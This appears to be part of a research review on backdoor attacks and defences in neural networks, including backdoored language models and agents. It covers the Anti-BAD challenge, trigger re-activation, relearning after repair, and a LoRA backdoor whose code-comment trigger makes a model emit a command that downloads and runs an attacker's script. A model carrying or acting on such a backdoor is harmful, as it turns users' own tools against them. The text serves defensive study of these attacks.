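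Jin and colleagues found that the backdoor survived best when the encoder had learned it together with the clean task. They attribute this to the two sharing features, so that fine-tuning for the task also preserves the backdoor. This would also explain why pruning neurons with low activation is not enough.

One specialised defence, CLIP-Inspector, did succeed, though it works only on CLIP models. It reconstructs a likely trigger from images unrelated to the task and uses that trigger to repair the model. It flagged all five backdoored models and lowered their ASR to 2.15%, with clean accuracy at 95.07%.

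The attack also requires the attacker to guess what the user will do with the encoder. When the attacker had prepared for photographs of house numbers and the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the trigger switched almost no images to the target class. The tests did not include FT-SAM, Feature Shift Tuning or the learned masks, so it is unknown whether these defences would remove such a backdoor after fine-tuning has activated it.

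### The Anti-BAD challenge for language models

Language models have fewer shared tests. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe *BackdoorLLM* as the first comprehensive benchmark of backdoors in models that generate text. The Anti-BAD Challenge, a competition at the 2026 IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning (SaTML), went further by asking teams to defend models without knowing the triggers.

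The Anti-BAD Challenge had two tasks each in generation, classification and multilingual classification. According to its *Starter Kit*, teams received three backdoored models for each task, based on popular architectures such as Llama and Qwen. They had no training data, clean versions of the models or information about the backdoors.

During the Anti-BAD Challenge's development phase, from November 2025 to January 2026, teams could measure their results on clean and triggered examples. The organisers then released new models and unlabelled inputs for a one-week test. The *Competition Rules* limited each method to 24 hours on one graphics processor and each team to five submissions per track.

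The organisers describe the scoring in two ways. The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios* page subtracts the ASR from the share of clean inputs that the model handles properly. The results page of the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) instead uses a geometric mean:

score = √(utility × backdoor mitigation).

If mitigation means 1 − ASR, a model with a utility of 90% and an ASR of 20% scores 70% by subtraction and 85% by the geometric mean. By subtraction, a model that gets everything wrong but never produces the target output scores 0, which is higher than the −10% for an undefended model with a utility of 90% and an ASR of 100%. The geometric mean gives both models 0, so it avoids one of the faults of the defence effectiveness rating.

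The table shows the final scores of the top three teams. The clean reference is a model trained without poisoned data, and the baseline is a weighted average of the backdoored models.

| Entry | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Classification 1 | Classification 2 | Multilingual 1 | Multilingual 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIST_ICT | 90.86 | 92.43 | 95.49 | 95.83 | 95.08 | 76.21 | 90.98 |
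| UNIST | 91.29 | 92.79 | 87.26 | 87.64 | 95.11 | 68.33 | 87.07 |
| ptrcklv | 89.69 | 93.64 | 83.90 | 91.69 | 94.30 | 67.32 | 86.76 |
| Clean reference | 87.29 | 89.44 | 88.15 | 91.86 | 96.82 | 71.14 | 87.45 |
| Baseline | 91.20 | 92.87 | 75.73 | 75.20 | 89.47 | 62.44 | 81.15 |

The winner scored higher overall than the clean reference. Most of its lead over the baseline came from classification, where it scored about 20 points higher. On the two generation tasks, simple averaging did slightly better than the winner, so those tasks hardly tested anything more sophisticated.

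Averaging may work so well because teams had three models with different backdoors. Suppose one of three toy classifiers has the weight of 4 on channel t and the other two have 0. The average is 1.33, so the trigger adds only 2.67 points to B, while a triggered A image still scores 3 for A. If all three classifiers had the same backdoor, averaging would change nothing. A user who downloads a single model would need to find others to average it with.

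ZDNet Korea reports that the runner-up, a team from the South Korean university UNIST, also merged models. For generation, the team stored the weights at lower precision, which alters them slightly, and then kept only what the models had in common. For classification and multilingual tasks, it compared backdoored models with normally trained ones and weakened the parameters that had changed abnormally. The team presumably obtained the normal models itself, since the organisers provided none.

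Some scores changed sharply between the development and final phases, which used different models. Two entries under the team name DCL scored 82% and 84% on the first multilingual task during development, but DCL's final score was 22.54%. Two other teams' scores rose from about 41% to about 94%. The clean reference scored about 95% and 97% in the two phases, so a change in difficulty can't explain these swings. The teams may have changed their methods between phases, but some methods probably also suited one set of backdoors and not the other.

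The challenge encouraged methods that need no training, so its results are only indirect evidence about defences that fine-tune the model. It also used a combined score, so readers cannot tell whether a low result came from a surviving backdoor or from poor answers to ordinary prompts.

### What a fair test needs

Researchers should choose a defence's settings without looking at the attack success rate, because a real defender can't measure it. A small change in one setting can determine whether a backdoor survives, as happened with the thresholds for Reconstructive Neuron Pruning. Tuning a setting separately for each attack, as Neural Attention Distillation did, therefore gives a defence an unfair advantage.

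Anti-BAD offers a good model for testing whether a defence works against new attacks. Researchers can develop the defence on one set of backdoors, fix its settings and stopping rule, and then test it on backdoors they haven't used before. Limiting the number of test attempts keeps them from tuning the defence to the new backdoors.

A defence should be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with that defence in mind, as well as against new backdoors. The attacker should know how the defence works and its usual settings, and should try several attack strengths. The backdoored network must also remain accurate enough for a user to accept it. Wang, Xiang and colleagues' adaptive test of activation clipping met most of these conditions, but it covered only a BadNets trigger.

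When a defence survives an adaptive attack, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard researchers tried to break it. Grond is a useful attack to add to these tests because it weakened defences that work in quite different ways. To test for a backdoor that activates later, researchers should also fine-tune the repaired model on a normal task before measuring the attack success rate (ASR).

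The way researchers calculate the ASR can also distort the result. Jin and colleagues report two versions for a dataset of tissue images with only two classes, tumour and no tumour. The first counts every triggered image that the network assigns to the target class, and it gave an older attack called Latent Backdoor an ASR of 57.02% on a ResNet-50. The second counts only images from the other class whose prediction the trigger changed to the target class, which reduced the ASR to 1.89%. For optimised triggers, researchers also need to take the same measurement on a clean network.

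Papers should report the worst result for each defence alongside the average, because an attacker who knows which defence is in use will choose the attack that works best against it. In Xu and Koffas's tests, Adversarial Neuron Pruning left an average attack success rate of 20.6% over the seven attacks in the first results table, but 67.73% for Adaptive-Blend.

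## Does a low attack success rate mean the backdoor is gone?

A low attack success rate (ASR) shows only that the trigger used in the test no longer works. A similar trigger might still work, and the model might relearn the backdoor from a few poisoned examples.

Suppose a defence in the toy classifier lowers the weight from channel t to the score of B from 4 to 1.4. The trigger sets t to 2, so a triggered A image scores 3 for A and 2.8 for B. The model classifies every such image correctly, and the ASR is zero. But a trigger that raises t to 2.2 adds 3.08 points to B and succeeds. The backdoor is also quick to relearn. If someone trains this weight on triggered A images labelled B, at a learning rate of 0.01, the original trigger works again after about 10 steps. Starting from a weight of 0, it would take about 100.

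### Do other triggers still work?

To find modified triggers of this kind, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for one small change to the original trigger that could be used on every image to make a repaired model predict the target class again. This worked across a range of backdoor attacks and defences. It also worked when the attacker could only query the repaired model, or had to develop the change on models she had repaired herself.

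They also measured how much of the backdoor's activity remained. For the neurons that respond most to the trigger, they compared activations on triggered images in the repaired, backdoored and clean models:

backdoor existence coefficient = average over layers of (R − C) / (1 − C),

where R is the similarity between the repaired and backdoored models, and C is the similarity between the clean and backdoored models. If R is 0.8 and C is 0.3, the coefficient is 0.71. It often stayed high when the ASR was close to zero. This shows that the activations remain, but not that they can still affect the output. If a defence sets the outgoing weight of channel t to zero, the trigger still raises t to 2, yet no trigger can change the answer through that channel.

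Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that even triggers that look nothing like the original can activate the same backdoor. Their networks reduce a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 numbers to 512 features, so many different changes to the image can produce the same change in the features. They estimate the direction in which the original trigger moves the features:

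d = (average features of triggered images − average features of clean images), scaled to length 1.

In a BadNets network, moving the features of clean images along d raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%. Fine-tuning can stop the original trigger from moving the features this way without changing how the final layer responds to d. In the toy classifier, this would be like cutting the link between the trigger patch and channel t but leaving the weight of 4 in place, so anything else that activated t would still make the classifier predict B.

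Abad and colleagues describe this argument as a proof that alternative triggers exist. It relies on assumptions about real networks, for example that most triggered images move in a similar direction, so it gives reason to expect such triggers but does not prove they exist.

To find alternative triggers, they start from a clean image and repeatedly adjust its pixels, within a limit, to increase

−(cross-entropy for the target class) + β × (inner product of the features and d).

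This search succeeded on at least 92% of CIFAR-10 images for unrepaired backdoored networks. It often still worked after networks had unlearned the original trigger through fine-tuning on triggered images with correct labels, even though the original trigger's ASR was close to chance for every attack except Input-aware. Abad and colleagues also tested BAN, which fine-tunes under neuron noise, and Neural Attention Distillation with a teacher trained only on clean data. The table gives the ASR for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

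| Attack | Original trigger, after BAN | Alternative triggers, after BAN | Original trigger, after distillation | Alternative triggers, after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Blended | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Input-aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

Clean networks gave the original triggers an ASR of about 10%, so by the usual measure most of these repairs succeeded completely.

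The high figures for alternative triggers are harder to interpret, because a small, optimised change can make many ordinary networks choose a wrong class. Abad and colleagues include d in the search to address this problem. But a search without d succeeded on 98.18% of images for the BadNets network before any repair, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. They report no search on networks that never had a backdoor, so it is unclear how many of the successes depend on a backdoor. The changes are also specific to each image, whereas an ordinary trigger works on almost any image without further computation.

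In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to generate image changes that reactivate the backdoor in a repaired model. Their first version also fooled clean models, so they added a penalty for fooling a model that had unlearned the real trigger. The resulting changes raised the ASR on triggered images by about 66 percentage points on average in repaired models but had little effect on clean models.

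This is stronger evidence that a usable part of the backdoor survives repair. Training the generator requires a copy of the repaired model that has relearned the backdoor, although Min and colleagues describe the attack as requiring only queries. When they built the generator for one repair method and used it against others, the attack success rate averaged 32.1%.

### How quickly does a repaired model relearn the backdoor?

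Min and colleagues also fine-tuned repaired classifiers for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. At a poisoning rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, fewer than 25 of the images had the trigger. The average attack success rate (ASR) returned to about 82% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning and about 85% after Feature Shift Tuning. FT-SAM and two other methods also failed this test. Clean networks kept a low ASR after the same training, so the few triggered images must have revived something the repairs had left behind.

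One kind of repair did keep the ASR low after further training. Min and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored ResNet-18 on images with the real trigger and correct labels. The average ASR was 1.34% after this repair and rose only to 2.22% after the further training. Abad and colleagues used a very similar kind of unlearning and still found alternative triggers. Either a model can resist relearning one trigger while remaining vulnerable to others, or many of those alternative triggers don't use the backdoor.

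To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of the original backdoored one. For most repairs, the ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than about half of the mixture. For unlearning with the real trigger, the ASR stayed low until the backdoored weights made up more than 80%. In the toy classifier, lowering the weight of 4 to 1.4 is a fragile repair, because a mixture with 4% of the backdoored weights restores the backdoor. If training had pushed the weight to −8, restoring the backdoor would take a mixture with 79% of the backdoored weights.

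Their proposed remedy, Path-Aware Minimisation, tries to move the model further away without the real trigger. The defender first reconstructs a likely trigger and adds it to clean images, keeping the correct labels. Each training step then has two parts:

1. Move a short distance from the current weights W towards the backdoored weights W₀, to W + ρ × (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖.
2. Compute the gradient there, on clean images and images with the reconstructed trigger, and use it to update W.

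Like FT-SAM, the method uses gradients computed at shifted weights, but it always shifts them towards the backdoored model. Suppose training has already reduced the toy classifier's weight of 4 to 0. A triggered A image with the correct label gives this weight a gradient of only 0.09, so ordinary training has almost stopped. Shifting the weight to 0.5 raises the gradient to 0.24, so training keeps reducing the weight.

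On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, Path-Aware Minimisation reduced the average ASR from 99.09% to 2.24%, and the relearning test raised it only to 4.55%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.57% to 92.68%. The method did worse on Tiny ImageNet, where accuracy fell by almost five points and the ASR rose from 1.56% to 7.48% after relearning. Min and colleagues used different values of ρ for different attacks on CIFAR-10, but found that any value above 0.3 gave similar results.

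Later work has found the same weakness in other repairs. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of FT-SAM, tested Adversarial Neuron Pruning and two newer methods. Brief retraining raised the ASR above 80% in most cases, while clean models resisted it. They argue that Path-Aware Minimisation is limited by how well the defender can reconstruct the trigger, and that reconstruction is hardest when the backdoor and the clean task share features. Their method searches for image changes that match the backdoor's features but preserve the main content of the image, and they report that it keeps the ASR low after attempts to reactivate the backdoor.

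*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) extends the test to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model that also takes images as input. After Fine-Pruning or Lipschitz-based pruning, 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore a high attack success rate. The rate rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify, the paper's own method, which removes suspicious directions from the weights. But the comparison doesn't include a model that never had a backdoor, so it doesn't show how much of the rise came from relearning the old backdoor rather than learning one from scratch.

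### What remains after removing a direction from a LoRA adapter?

*Suppression Is Not Erasure* examines direction removal in more detail, mainly on Qwen2.5-0.5B with a LoRA adapter on 168 of the model's weight matrices ("modules"). The trigger is a code comment, and the target output is a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. Other suffixes also triggered the backdoor, with an average attack success rate of 60.4% across 20 of them.

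For each module, the defender adds short suffixes to ordinary prompts and finds the main direction, u, in which the adapter's output changes. She then removes that direction from the adapter's output matrix U:

new U = U − u(uᵀU).

This edit took a few seconds and reduced the attack success rate from 60.4% to 0.0%. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, because polite suffixes such as "thank you" give nearly the same direction u. This happens because u tends to lie close to the direction in which the adapter writes most strongly, whether or not the adapter has a backdoor. The edit therefore harms clean adapters too. One that had learned to reply concisely averaged 56 characters per reply before the edit and 119 after it.

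The edit also leaves the adapter's input matrix V unchanged, so the trigger still produces the activations V × input. The paper's theorem gives the gradient of U along the removed direction when someone trains the adapter on poisoned examples:

gradient along u = constant × average of (uᵀg) × (V × input)ᵀ,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the module's output. If the activations and errors don't cancel out on average, the first training step starts to write the direction back. In the toy classifier, this is what happens if a defender sets the weight of 4 to 0 but the trigger still raises t to 2. A triggered A image with the label B then gives the weight a gradient of −1.91.

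The gradient along u was non-zero in all 168 modules. On average, it made up 3.5% of the squared gradient, about 31 times the share expected for a random direction. This shows that the removed direction can come back, but not that it comes back faster than a clean model would learn the same backdoor, since a clean adapter would also have non-zero gradients on poisoned examples.

The relearning test addresses this question by merging the repaired adapter into the base model, attaching a new adapter and training it on five poisoned examples. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on 12 prompts. The NEEDLE and LoRA-Patch rows show adapted versions that edit the adapter's weights, whereas the original LoRA-Patch changes no weights.

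| Starting model | ASR before | After one epoch | After two epochs | Loss in first epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction removed from U | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.399 |
| NEEDLE | 58.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.080 |
| LoRA-Patch | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.235 |
| Six directions removed from U and V | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 1.981 |
| Base model without an adapter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 2.270 |
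| Clean adapter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41.7% | 3.020 |
| Six directions replaced with clean ones | 0.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 2.646 |

Traces of the backdoor let the repaired adapter relearn it about one epoch sooner than the clean base model. After two epochs the clean model was just as vulnerable, and after three the ASR was 100% in every row. No repair can make a model immune to further poisoning, so the fair comparison is with how quickly a clean model learns the same backdoor.

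The theorem doesn't fully explain these results, because merging the adapter into the base model leaves no separate matrix V. When the researchers set U to zero and kept V, the model relearned the backdoor no faster than the base model. Relearning speed depended on how much of the trigger's effect remained in the merged weights. Removing more directions from both matrices reduced the remaining effect from 58% to 12% of its original size, and the attack success rate after one epoch fell from 100% to 0%.

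The last row of the table shows the result of filling the gaps with directions from a clean adapter. In a larger test with 50 prompts and three runs, the attack success rate after two epochs was 43.3%, about the same as the clean adapter's 42.0%. This repair requires a trustworthy clean adapter, and a defender who already has one for the same task may not need the suspect adapter.

### Can the trigger still do harm when the target output is rare?

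*When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors in world models, which predict how an environment will change after each possible action. A controller uses these predictions to choose an action. In a backdoored world model, the trigger leads to an internal state where the attacker's chosen action appears to have the best outcome, so the user's own controller selects it.

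The table shows repairs of a world model that controls a simulated two-jointed arm. The cosine measures how similar each action is to the attacker's, and a value above 0.8 counts as a close match.

| Repair | Task success, clean | Task success, triggered | Average cosine | Close matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 10.6% | 0.948 | 95.0% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 81% | 8% | 0.399 | 39.2% |
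| Fine-Pruning, 10% | 82% | 7% | 0.388 | 38.7% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning, 20% | 77% | 5% | 0.694 | 61.5% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning, 80% | 32% | 16% | 0.067 | 23.1% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 67% | 5% | 0.220 | 27.2% |

Most repairs greatly reduced the average match between triggered actions and the attacker's action. But at least 27% of triggered actions were still close matches, except after heavy pruning that ruined ordinary control. Riaño and colleagues conclude that the backdoor still directs more than a quarter of the actions. This overstates the backdoor's influence at the lower percentages, because an action in a random direction would count as a close match about 20% of the time when there are only two joints.

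Task failure is clearer evidence that harm remains. With the trigger present, the repaired models almost never completed the task, whereas clean world models kept most of their performance. A simulated walker is an even clearer example. After Adversarial Neuron Pruning at 20%, none of its triggered actions closely matched the attacker's, so its attack success rate was zero. But it scored 920 without the trigger and 22 with it, while a clean world model scored 940 in both cases.

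More aggressive fine-tuning removed the trigger's effect on the walker but also greatly reduced its normal performance. The walker then scored between 648 and 670 with or without the trigger, compared with 961 without the trigger before the repair. When clean data were limited, fine-tuning this aggressively destroyed almost all ordinary control.

### When suppression may be enough

Suppression may be enough if nobody changes the model after the repair and the attacker can use only one fixed trigger. For example, an attacker might poison a public image collection so that a particular sticker would fool any classifier trained on it, but have no further access to the model. In that case, it does not matter whether the classifier could relearn the backdoor. Compression counts as a change, however, because making a model's weights sparse can activate a dormant backdoor.

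Even when the attacker has more access, a repaired model adds only limited risk over a clean one. An attacker who can optimise a separate change for each image can often fool a clean classifier too. One who can poison later fine-tuning data may be able to plant a new backdoor in a clean model, as the five examples did in the base model within two epochs. The leftover backdoor matters most when the attacker can add a little poisoned data, but not enough to teach a clean model the same behaviour.

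Unlearning one trigger can sometimes disable others. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), Bouger and colleagues planted up to four backdoors in the same language-model agent, then trained away one whose trigger the defender knew. In total, this also removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors (87%). The eight that survived would still be a problem for a defender who doesn't know their triggers.

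A low attack success rate is not enough to show that the backdoor is gone, even when the trigger is fixed and the model is frozen. The walker still failed whenever the same trigger appeared, with no further training. Researchers therefore also need to check that the repaired model behaves correctly on triggered inputs, which for a classifier means measuring its accuracy on them.
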